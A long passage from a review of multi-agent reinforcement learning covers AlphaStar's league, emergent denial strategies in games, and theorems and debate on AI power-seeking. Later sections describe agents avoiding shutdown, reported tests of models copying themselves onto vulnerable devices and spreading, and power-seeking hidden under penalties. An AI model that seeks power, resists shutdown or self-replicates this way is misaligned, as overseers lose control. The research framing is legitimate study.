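In capture the flag, agents drew both teammates and opponents from the population, and selection changed their rewards. AlphaStar has no teammates, so its population supplies only opponents. Vinyals and colleagues kept the reward for winning fixed and controlled whom each agent played and how often.

### One network, one army

StarCraft II players start with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings, soldiers and research. Each player commands one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and sees only what is near their own units. A player who loses every building loses the game.

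Each AlphaStar action sets an order, the units that carry it out, the target, and the time until the agent next looks at the game. A single action can send a whole group of soldiers against one target. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. The network chooses the parts of an action one after another, and each choice depends on the earlier ones.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), Tencent's smaller reproduction of AlphaStar, shows how much the network's design affects army control. In one version, the network decided separately whether each unit belonged in a group, and often left out a few that did. Another version compared units mainly by their positions on the map. It tended to move units that stood close together and rarely gave separate orders to one or two.

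### Starting from human games

Every AlphaStar agent begins by imitating games played by the top 22% of human players. The program also summarises each game in a statistic that records the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In reinforcement learning, main agents play some games with one of these statistics as an extra input and earn extra reward for following it. The penalty for straying from human play applies whenever an agent's action probabilities move away from those of the imitation agent.

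Vinyals and colleagues explain why an agent would struggle to learn by trial and error alone. An agent that fights well with ground troops becomes weaker if it builds aircraft before it can use them. It would need the right sequence of thousands of steps before aircraft became useful, and random variation would almost never produce that sequence.

Imitation alone produced a strong player, which ranked above 84% of human players.

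### How self-play can go in circles

Suppose StarCraft had only three strategies, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 90% of games. An agent that plays A and trains only against itself gains by switching to C, then to B. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but the next improvement takes the agent back to A, where it started.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all past versions equally often. If a third of the past versions play A, a third play B and a third play C, an agent playing A wins 50% of its games against A, 90% against B and 10% against C, or 50% on average. The same holds for B and C, so switching gains nothing. A player that picks one of the three at random for each game wins half its games against any opponent, so nobody can exploit it.

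Cycles like this occurred in AlphaStar's league. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games, and found around 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter and around 200 among main agents only. The larger number of exploiters explains little of this gap. If main agents made up about 30% of the players, chance alone would give a ratio of about 40 to 1, but the observed ratio was about 15,000 to 1.

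### Choosing opponents by how often they win

Playing every past version equally often wastes games against opponents the agent almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agent A meets a past player B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

Here x_B is A's chance of beating B, and the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The function f takes one of two forms:

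- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p favours the opponents that beat the agent most often. A larger p makes this preference stronger.
- f_var(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

With three possible opponents and p = 2, the rule works out as follows:

| Agent's chance of beating the opponent | Share of games, equal choice | Share with f_hard | Share with f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
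| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The rule matters most when a league is large and a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of 899 past players and loses 90% of its games against one other. If all 900 are equally likely to be chosen, it meets that one player about once in 900 games. With f_hard and p = 2, it meets that player about once in 12 games, so it has far more chances to learn a defence.

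The rule also applies outside StarCraft. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid the games that fictitious self-play wastes on opponents that are too weak or too strong.

### Main agents and exploiters

The league's twelve learning members trained for 44 days. There were three types, which differed in their opponents and in when they restarted from the imitation agent.

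| Type | Number | Trains against | Adds a frozen copy to the league | Returns to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | The latest main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main agents it can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | The current main agents, or often their earlier versions while it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Each time it adds a copy |
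| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players in the league | When it beats all of them in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With a 25% chance each time it adds a copy |

Main agents and league exploiters use f_hard by default. Main exploiters use f_var when they train against earlier versions, because a new exploiter learns little if it loses every game. Han and colleagues calculated that main exploiters were reset about once a day and league exploiters about every two days. The resets encourage exploiters to look for new strategies instead of refining old ones.

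An exploiter can also teach a main agent a bad habit. For a time, a strong exploiter in TStarBot-X's league was walling off its base and then attacking quickly from the air. During that period, the main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, even before seeing any aircraft.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's components in a reduced set-up with one map and only Protoss against Protoss games. Training lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what a main agent received in the full run. The league had only main agents unless stated otherwise. On the rating scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's Very Easy bot 418 and its Elite bot 603.

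| What varied | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| League members | Main agents only | 1540 |
| | With main exploiters | 1693 |
| | With main and league exploiters | 1824 |
| Choice of opponents | All past players equally often | 1143 |
| | Past players by the f rule | 1273 |
| | Self-play only | 1519 |
| | Half self-play, half the f rule | 1540 |
| Human data | None | 149 |
| | Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
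| | Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1020 |
| | With the penalty for straying from human play | 1400 |
| | With the reward for following human strategies | 1540 |

Human data made the largest difference. Without it, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy bot, although a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points and had a larger effect on the league as a whole. The league's score when each side uses its best mix of players rose from 6% with main agents only to 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

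Self-play scored only 21 points below the mixture and far above fictitious self-play, although Vinyals and colleagues write that it "does not work well in isolation". Its weakness was forgetting. Its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

More recent evidence also suggests that simple methods deserve more credit. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) conducted over 7,000 training runs in five games with hidden information. Methods based on fictitious play did not outperform general-purpose methods such as proximal policy optimization, which was used to train OpenAI Five. The result may not carry over to StarCraft II, because the researchers could compute exactly how exploitable each policy was in these five games, which is impossible in StarCraft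 II.

### The test against human players

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts and against people who had agreed to take part. Its rating was 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players. That comparison covers the roughly 90,000 players on the European server who had played enough in recent months to have a rank, so about 180 of them were rated higher.

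AlphaStar played under conditions closer to a human player's than an earlier version had. It saw the game through a camera view, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds and reacted with a delay. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, judged the conditions fair. AlphaStar played on only four maps, all of which it had trained on.

A version from the middle of training played 60 games with each race, and the final version later played 30 with each. Vinyals and colleagues state that these games do not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. Most opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to look for weaknesses.

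### Where the cooperation lies

*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October announcement of the final system, compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the flaws in that player's game. The comparison describes their effect on the main agent well, but the exploiters are rewarded for winning, not for the main agent's improvement. The designers decided who would exploit whom, and the main agents improve because they have to keep playing against the strategies the exploiters find.

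The cooperation in AlphaStar happens during training, because one network gives all the orders in a match. AlphaStar is therefore poor evidence on whether separate agents learn to work together, but good evidence on how a set of opponents shapes what a single agent learns.

Main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. The main agents also did better over time against 17 test strategies that were not part of their training. But an exploiter can also fail because it is no longer good enough to find its target's weaknesses, and later work by another group supports this explanation.

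### Early attacks, raids on workers and expansions

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of a preliminary version, gives the fullest description of how strategies changed. This version played only Protoss on one map and beat two professionals, TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Early in its league, agents favoured quick, risky attacks. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base. Another used Dark Templar, soldiers the enemy cannot see without special detectors. Agents later dropped these attacks. Some built more workers than usual, and others sacrificed two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

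The Oracle raid is the closest thing to resource denial that DeepMind reports. The attacker gives up two expensive units and gains nothing to spend, but the opponent collects fewer resources.

Keeping an opponent from expanding would be a stronger form of denial. Irpan (2019) explains that a new base brings more income in the long run, but the earlier a player builds one, the more exposed that player is to attack. An agent that punished early expansion could limit its opponent's income without a decisive battle. Vinyals and colleagues do not report any such strategy, but they published the replays of AlphaStar's online games, so researchers could count how often it attacked newly built bases and compare this with the imitation agent.

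| Strategy | What AlphaStar's developers report | Was it in human games? |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon rush | Favoured early in the January league | Yes, the developers list it among the human strategies in their tests |
| Dark Templar rush | Favoured early in the January league | Very probably, since a later collection of human openings includes one |
| Extra workers | Replaced the early rushes | Not stated |
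| Sacrificing two Oracles to disrupt workers | Appeared later in the January league | Human players do open with Oracles, but DeepMind does not say whether they sacrificed them this way |
| Stopping the opponent from expanding | Not reported | Not stated |

The two early attacks are therefore weak examples of emergence. The league may have done more to teach agents when to abandon them. The Oracle sacrifice is a better candidate, but DeepMind doesn't report how often it happened or compare it with human replays.

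### Weaknesses found later

Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's games against people and found less variety than the training method might suggest. In every Zerg-against-Zerg game, AlphaStar built its army from the same four unit types. In one game, it tended to ignore a human player's worker that stayed hidden outside its view, and it lost to a rush of workers and defensive buildings.

When Han and colleagues tried to copy the league with one main agent, four exploiters and far less computing power than DeepMind, nearly all the agents settled on a few unit types within five days. They then added exploiters that started from imitation agents specialised in particular strategies, and others that continued from earlier exploiters, which made the league more varied. Three ranked human players, none described as a professional, each played the main agent at a different point in its training.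 It lost only one game, to the player who faced it after 33 days.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the public replays, top-ranked players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. It attributes these losses to poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was building. The losses to the cannon rush are surprising because it was one of the 17 test strategies. AlphaStar may have learned to beat the version its test opponents played, but people can vary the strategy.

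Huang and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters lost their ability to beat the main agent later in training. Their explanation is that an exploiter starting from human imitation has to search the whole range of strategies for something that beats an increasingly strong opponent. They gave most of their exploiters a narrower task:

- Some start from the latest main agent and refine one of the human strategies with which it wins most often.
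- Others start from the imitation agent and learn a human strategy that the main agent carries out poorly. They earn reward for each correct step until their first mistake.

They also trained the agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded scouting that improved the prediction. Both changes helped in separate tests. After ten days, the new main agent won 44% of games against its toughest opponent from the two leagues, compared with 1% for the copy of AlphaStar.

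The 1% figure is for Huang and colleagues' own copy of AlphaStar, trained for ten days on one map with one race, so it is weak evidence of how the original would have done. They also overstate their savings when they claim to have used "orders of magnitude" less computing, since by their own figures their main agent trained for about a quarter as many steps as AlphaStar's.

Their test against professionals was stricter than AlphaStar's because three professionals each played 20 games against the same agent and could watch replays between games. The agent won 32 of the 60, but its win rate fell as the players learned its habits.

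No league has yet produced a policy that can't be exploited. In a two-player test in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newly trained exploiter beat a league-trained policy in 94% of games, and it also learned to beat the policies from every other method tested. League training made policies harder to exploit, but they were still far from unbeatable.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) played StarCraft II with two models that were not trained on the game. The language model GPT-6 set long-term goals, and a faster model picked each action. The system won both its games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. Before any league training, AlphaStar's imitation agent had already beaten the Elite bot, which is at the same difficulty level, in 96% of games, though with a different match-up and game version.

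Ma and colleagues also tested small battles in which the faster model chose each unit's action separately under a shared plan. The system destroyed 37.7% of enemy units, up from 16.5% for an earlier version without the plan, but it still won only 7 of 105 battles. Other improvements made at the same time may account for some of the gain. The units had no way to divide targets among themselves, a problem that AlphaStar largely avoids because one decision can command many units at once.

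## Which strategies were designed and which were discovered

AlphaStar began by imitating human games, some of which contained cannon rushes, whereas the reward for hide-and-seek included no term for ramps. The agents in the four projects therefore had very different amounts left to discover. The strongest claim one could make for these experiments is that training agents in teams produces joint strategies of denial and control that nobody designed. To support all of that claim, a strategy must be one that the designers neither rewarded nor showed to the agents, and that a single agent could not carry out.

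### Sorting the strategies

Every strategy relies on some rule of its game, so the third column below lists a rule or fault only if the designers could easily have set it differently and the strategy would fail or be pointless without it.

| Strategy | Named in the reward? | Special rule or fault it needs | In human data used for training? | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building shelters and locking ramps away (hide-and-seek) | No | Only the team that locked an object can unlock it | No | One |
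| Box surfing (hide-and-seek) | No | Agents can push themselves along while standing on a box | No | One |
| Locking every box (hide-and-seek) | No | The unlocking rule, and box surfing | No | One, but often too slow |
| Walling seekers into a corner (food protection) | No | Seekers cannot move at first, but hiders can push them | No | Unknown |
| Removing a rival (Gathering) | No | A beam that puts players out of the game | No | One |
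| Guarding a territory (commons game) | No | The same kind of beam | No | One, if the area is easy to defend |
| Denying creeps (Dota 2) | Yes | Heroes may kill their own side's creeps | No | One |
| Controlling the enemy's safe lane (Dota 2) | Nearly, through towers | None | No | Probably several |
| Attacking as a group of five (Dota 2) | Nearly, through buildings | None | No | Several |
| Waiting in the opponents' base (capture the flag) | Nearly, through picking up the flag | A captured flag reappears at its base | No | Two |
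| Standing in diagonal rows (workers and cities) | Unclear | Units cannot move diagonally | Unclear | Several |
| Cannon rush (StarCraft II) | Not directly | None | Yes | One |
| Sacrificing Oracles to disrupt workers (StarCraft II) | No | None | Unclear | One |

The reward explicitly specifies only one of the thirteen strategies. Nine depend on a special rule or fault, but that does not mean they were designed. For example, the rules allow hiders to lock ramps, but the hiders had to learn whether doing so was useful, and they did not start locking ramps away until about 110 million games into training.

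A single agent can carry out most of the strategies furthest from the reward. Three strategies that need several agents (lane control, group attacks and waiting in the opponents' base) are one step from a rewarded event. The corner trap and the rows of workers are therefore the best candidates for strategies that were both collective and discovered. However, it is unknown whether a lone hider could learn the trap, and it is unclear how close the workers' reward came to rewarding the rows directly.

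In hide-and-seek, a lone hider facing a lone seeker went through the same stages as larger teams, so Baker and colleagues overstate the case when they write that agents must learn to coordinate within their team at every stage. Teammates do help hiders carry out the strategy of locking every box. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned this strategy, probably, according to Baker and colleagues, because teams of one or two often run out of time before they have locked everything. A lone hider can therefore discover the strategy but often can't finish without teammates to share the work.

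### Why denial pays as well as gain

Denial is common in the table largely because most of these games are zero-sum. If V is the return one side can expect and U the return the other side can expect, then

V + U = 0, so V = −U

In a zero-sum game, an action that lowers the opposing team's return raises the team's own return by the same amount. Training does not reward harm to an opponent separately, so it reinforces whichever useful action the agents find and can repeat reliably. Hiders can therefore learn to lock ramps away from seekers without any preference for depriving them.

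How far this argument applies depends on the reward. If a side's value is its own score plus w times the other side's score, then lowering the other side's score by x changes that value by −w × x.

| w | Kind of game | Direct value of lowering the other's score by x | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Zero-sum | +x | Dota 2, once each hero's reward has the enemy average subtracted |
| 0 | Each player for itself | 0 | Gathering |
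| 1 | Common payoff | −x | Commons agents that value every apple equally |

In the middle row, denial pays only if it frees something the agent can use, as it did in Gathering when apples were scarce.

The argument also weakens when there are more than two sides. Suppose a team's reward is its own score minus the average score of its rivals, and it gives up 1 point to destroy something worth 2 points to one rival. With one rival, its reward rises by 1 point (−1 + 2). With three rivals, its reward falls by a third of a point (−1 + 2/3), because the other two rivals benefit from the attack without giving up any points. All four projects used two-sided contests, where denying points to a rival increases the reward most.

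MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, explain that self-play has a general guarantee only in two-player games with a constant total reward. In these games, if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, the resulting strategy does well against any later opponent. Three-against-three hide-and-seek resembles a two-player game because each team shares one reward, but the guarantee does not strictly apply because the six agents see different things and choose separately.

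An agent without an opponent gains nothing merely from depriving others of resources. It still gains from controlling whatever its task requires and from removing obstacles, which could include a person able to switch it off. The game experiments provide little evidence about this case, because OpenAI's agents without opponents were rewarded only for novelty and had no task for which control would have been useful.

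### Power-seeking, good play or loopholes

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying alive or acquiring resources, because those means serve so many goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known formulation in 2012. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) cites hide-and-seek as a rudimentary example, because both teams learned to control objects that mattered only because they affected the reward. Carlsmith adds that agents in a contest have reason to control things that only their opponents could use, and that this could matter in conflicts between people and AI systems.

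The other games strengthen this case, since agents in Gathering learned to remove rivals even though the game is not zero-sum. Hide-and-seek is also a small test of whether agents with different goals learn the same means of reaching them. Hiders that also earned points for food still locked the ramps away, but they could eat only while hidden, so earning food also required hiding. A proper test would give hiders many unrelated rewards in the same world and count how many lead to ramp locking, but Baker and colleagues did not report one.

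A sceptic can accept these facts and call the behaviour good play. The designers gave the hiders the ability to lock objects, a head start and a zero-sum reward. Chess players also try to restrict their opponent's pieces, and we can't infer from this how they would behave away from the board. On this view, the zero-sum reward explains why the hiders denied the seekers resources, without any general tendency to seek power. The agents also gave up control when it brought no benefit, as when the hiders ignored the largest food square. Carlsmith concedes part of this. He notes that the trainers were not trying to discourage the agents from taking resources, and that the set-up looks designed to test whether tool use would emerge, though he had not investigated its history.

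However, instrumental convergence also predicts agents that seek control only when it is worth the effort. Carlsmith makes this point about people, few of whom devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The disagreement is therefore about how often control is worth the effort outside contests, and experiments that consist of contests cannot settle it.

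The remaining view is that the most striking strategies are loopholes, such as box surfing, removing ramps through a flaw in the simulated physics and trapping seekers before they could move. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and they might have been right if box surfing had been impossible. This view explains the surprises well, but it doesn't explain the shelters, the guarded territories or the attacks on rivals when food was scarce, which all use the games' ordinary rules. Loopholes still matter, because agents that work on computers also operate in an environment full of faults.

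In the food protection game, a stricter penalty near the outer wall changed how the hiders trapped the seekers but did not stop them, which complicates attempts to train such behaviour away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises a similar concern that punishing power-seeking in advanced systems could teach them to do it discreetly, because seeking power often leads to outcomes that earn reward. The game is only an analogy, since its designers did not intend the penalty to prevent the trap.

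### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) approached the question with mathematics instead of examples in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modeled a Markov decision process with a finite set of states, a reward for each state, and one agent that always knows which state it is in. They then asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

In a small example, an agent at a fork can go left to a single final state, L, or right to a junction that leads to either of two final states, R₁ and R₂. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. The best reward is at L in two of them and on the right in four, so going right is optimal twice as often as going left.

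Turner and colleagues measure the value of having options with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest return the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent cannot change it. The factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward at each final state is a random number between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 at L, where the agent has no choice, and 2/3 at the junction, where it can pick the better of two final states.

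In general, if the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A related theorem shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to end up in larger sets of lasting states. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible.

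The theorems fit the team games poorly in several respects:

- They concern optimal policies, and the seekers took 380 million games to find box surfing.
- They assume the agent knows the full state, whereas hide-and-seek agents see only what is in front of them.
- They treat everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, whereas in self-play the opponents keep learning.

Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when policies that seek POWER disempower other agents, and Turner repeats this in the later thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

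Denying opponents a resource can also reduce an agent's own options. For example, hiders that push a ramp out of the play area can no longer use it themselves. The zero-sum argument predicts this action, but a theorem about an agent's own options does not predict it by itself.

### Objections to the theorems

One objection to the word "most" is that the theorems count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

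Another objection is that trained agents need not pursue their reward as a goal. Turner now raises this objection to work in his own line of research. In a note added to a later article on power in games, he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify goals. In his view, a reward acts more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly address trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and prove that it is then likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. The proof depends on the agent having learned a goal, which is part of what Turner questions.

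Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that are often conflated in the argument for AI risk. Power may help an agent achieve its goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue some power without going as far as disempowering humanity. He compares power to money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the catastrophic version of the claim.

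The reward in hide-and-seek depends only on whether hiders are seen and whether agents leave the play area, so the agents have nothing like the scruples Thorstad discusses to weigh against winning. The experiments therefore show what agents do when control helps them win and nothing in their training counts against it. They provide little evidence about agents with several values.

Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power is a convergent goal to some extent, but that this often does little to predict behavior, because an agent's options can't be clearly ranked by power until we know what it wants. Convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. The corner trap is the game strategy closest to this condition, because walled-in seekers can hardly interfere with anything, which would suit hiders with many different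 goals.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) is more confident, claiming that power-seeking has been proven or measured wherever that is currently possible. Its evidence includes tools that Harris (2022) used to measure power in small simulated worlds with several agents. But it notes that the theorems describe tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any particular agent.

### Power between opponents

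Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended POWER to games with several players. A player's POWER is the most it could expect to earn, given how the others are playing. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of their POWER is at least that total, because each player's best reply earns at least as much as the player is already earning. The sum equals the total only if every player is already using a best reply, which is a Nash equilibrium.

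The earlier hide-and-seek example illustrates this, if a whole way of playing counts as one action. Before the seekers learned to use ramps, hiders in a closed shelter with a ramp left loose earned +144 and the seekers −144. The seekers could have earned +64 by using the ramp, so their POWER was at least 64 and the hiders' was 144. The sum was at least 208, although the actual rewards summed to zero. By locking the ramp, the hiders removed an opportunity the seekers had not yet learned to use.

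If the seekers had had no other way in, locking the ramp would have lowered their POWER to −144 and the sum to zero. But they could have surfed in on a box, so their POWER stayed higher during the roughly 270 million games in which they didn't. POWER is hard to measure in a complex game because it depends on the best available strategy, whether or not any agent has found it.

Stavrianos concludes more broadly that power becomes scarcer as players improve and leave fewer mistakes to exploit, but this is proven only for constant-sum games. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards can all reach their maximum POWER at the same time, and a follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesizes a general link between aligned rewards and scarcity. If that is right, one teammate's gain in power need not reduce another's, and competition for power should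 ease as rewards become more aligned.

### Do groups have a reason to seize resources?

Some recent work applies instrumental convergence to groups of agents that have no opponent. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as an organisation of up to nine agents that share one reward. They warn that because such groups perform better as they grow, more capable groups may have instrumental incentives to seize resources. For this they cite Zhou and Freeman's (2026) post on Anthropic's research site, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

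The citation supports only part of the warning. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* appears to cover the same research. Anthropic tested whether models could find vulnerable internet-connected devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading without human help. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could perform the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. The tests measured whether models could copy themselves, not whether a group of agents would want to.

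The case for an incentive therefore rests on reasoning. If each additional copy raises the group's reward, computers to run more copies on are useful for almost any task, even without a zero-sum contest. In the formula above, w is 0 for the owner of the computers, so the owner's loss does not affect the group's reward. But the incentive can shape training only if the group can add members. In Avalon-M1, the software limits how many specialists the lead agent can hire and blocks attempts to exceed the limit, so those attempts could not earn extra reward.

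### Who holds the plan when every member runs the same weights

Parameter sharing raises a different problem for the idea of a joint strategy. Let θ stand for the shared network and cᵢ for everything that member i has observed and remembers. The probability that a team of n members takes the actions a₁ to aₙ is

π(a₁ | θ, c₁) × π(a₂ | θ, c₂) × … × π(aₙ | θ, cₙ)

Team members each draw their actions separately, so they cannot make one random choice as a team. If two hiders need to block two doors and each picks a door at random, they will block both only half the time. If they can see each other, the rule "whoever is further left takes the left door" works every time and needs no message. Both hiders follow the same rule because they run the same network.

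In that case neither hider has to plan for the team. Training has put the rule into the weights, and the hiders' positions determine who does what. Zarov and colleagues compare their agents' shared weights to a gene pool, because the agents specialise only through what each has in its context, and training reinforces successful roles along with their actions. OpenAI Five is a partial exception to the formula, because one step in its network combines information from all five copies.

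Hide-and-seek strategies can emerge without shared weights, since agents with separate networks reached the same stages. But those networks trained together long enough that they could have developed shared conventions.

### A test for a team strategy

The corner trap in the food protection game is the best strategy to test, and several experiments would help show whether it belongs to the team.

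The simplest test would train a lone hider with as much preparation time as the whole team had combined. If three hiders had 100 steps each, the lone hider would get 300. If it learned to wall in both seekers, the team had contributed only extra working time.

A second experiment would mix hiders from two separate training runs that had both learned the trap. If the original teams each succeeded in 90% of games and mixed teams in 50%, the drop would mean that the strategy depends on habits the original teammates shared, since each hider is as skilled as before. If mixed teams did just as well, the trap would look more like a set of individual skills that happen to combine. Copies from one run would not work for this test because they all have the same habits.

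Because the hiders share the same weights, researchers could also run a third experiment, swapping the memories of two hiders in the middle of a game. If the hider that was pushing a seeker went to fetch the box instead, its role was stored in its memory. If it kept pushing, the role probably followed from its position and what it could see.

For the trap to count as a team strategy, the lone hider should fail despite the extra time, and the mixed teams should do clearly worse than the original ones. Training would take the most time. If one sample is one time step, simulating the original 70 billion samples would take about ten hours at the speed that Shacklett and colleagues reached with the main game, not counting the time needed to train the networks.

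## New partners, changed rules and physical robots

A learned strategy may depend on the number of objects in the game, the habits of a partner, the faults of an opponent or the physics of a simulator. Researchers have tested the effect of changing each factor, mostly using different agents and games for different factors.

### More hiders, ramps and boxes

The smallest change is to add more of the players or objects the agents already know. Baker and colleagues took trained hide-and-seek agents and, with no further training, put them into games with four to six hiders instead of one to three, three or four ramps instead of two, and more boxes than before. The hiders' reward fell gradually with extra hiders and ramps, but hardly at all with extra boxes. The network can take in extra objects because it processes every box with the same weights and then combines the results in a way that works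 for any number of boxes.

A lower reward here doesn't necessarily mean worse play. The whole team loses its point if one hider is visible, so six hiders have a harder task than three, and four ramps take longer to lock than two. The seekers were also in conditions they hadn't trained in, so the reward measures only how the two sides did against each other.

### Five new tasks

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills helped with other tasks. They reset the last layer of the trained network, then trained the network further on single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects. For comparison, they trained two other networks on these tasks, one from scratch and one pretrained with count-based exploration.

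| Task | What the agent must do | Effect of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and judge how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
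| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder with eight boxes | Same final reward as from scratch, learned slightly more slowly |

The last row is surprising because hiders build shelters in almost every game. Baker and colleagues believe that the network's skills are entangled, with the parts that produce one behaviour mixed up with those that produce others, so further training cannot easily reuse one skill alone. On this account, the three gains came from reusing features, such as those that track where objects are, whereas a gain on Shelter Construction would have required reusing the building skill itself.

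Their comparison of agents from different stages of training supports this. On Lock and Return, agents from each successive phase did better, and those from the last of the six phases did 20% better than those from the first. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first phase, which had not yet learned to use boxes, did about as well as agents from later ones.

The task also differs from the game in ways that may matter. A hider builds around itself and often uses existing walls, while the test requires a shelter around a separate object in an empty room. The experiment does not show whether the network had a general building skill it could not reuse or a narrower skill than it appeared to have.

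### More heroes and a new version of the game

OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. To see how a larger pool would affect training speed, Berner and colleagues trained agents with pools of different sizes and compared how quickly each reached a given skill level. Early in training, agents with 80 heroes progressed at about 0.8 times the speed of those with 17. The test favoured small pools because the researchers evaluated every agent on the same five heroes.

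From this, Berner and colleagues estimated that an agent with 80 heroes could become as strong as Rerun, the agent OpenAI later trained from scratch, with about 20% more training. Training at exactly 0.8 times the speed would take 25% more time. The bigger uncertainty is that the test covered only the start of training, and they note that the slowdown could grow later. OpenAI's failure to get a larger hero pool ready for its professional matches suggests that it might.

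The test also measures the extra training needed to learn more heroes, not the ability to play with unfamiliar ones. Similarly, the agent adapted to rule changes by keeping its network and continuing to train. Dota 2's publisher released new versions of the game during the project, and OpenAI moved its agent to one of them eight days before the match against the world champions.

Further training may not be enough by itself for agents to adapt, because a habit learned under old conditions can prevent them from finding out that the conditions have changed. Early agents always lost to Roshan, a powerful creature that waits at a fixed place on the map, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to go near it. The developers solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in training games, so that weak agents sometimes won.

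### Why copies form private conventions

A change of partner can hurt performance far more than a change in the number of boxes. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that have to avoid a collision. Robots that train together learn to swerve to the same side, and either side works. Robots from two separate training runs crash half the time. The problem never appears between copies of one network, because they always make the same choice. Two hiders that learn a rule for dividing the doors between them could fail in the same way when paired with a hider from another run that learned the opposite rule.

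Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show how training can leave agents unable to coordinate with new partners. Two players each pull a lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9.

- Copies trained together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time.
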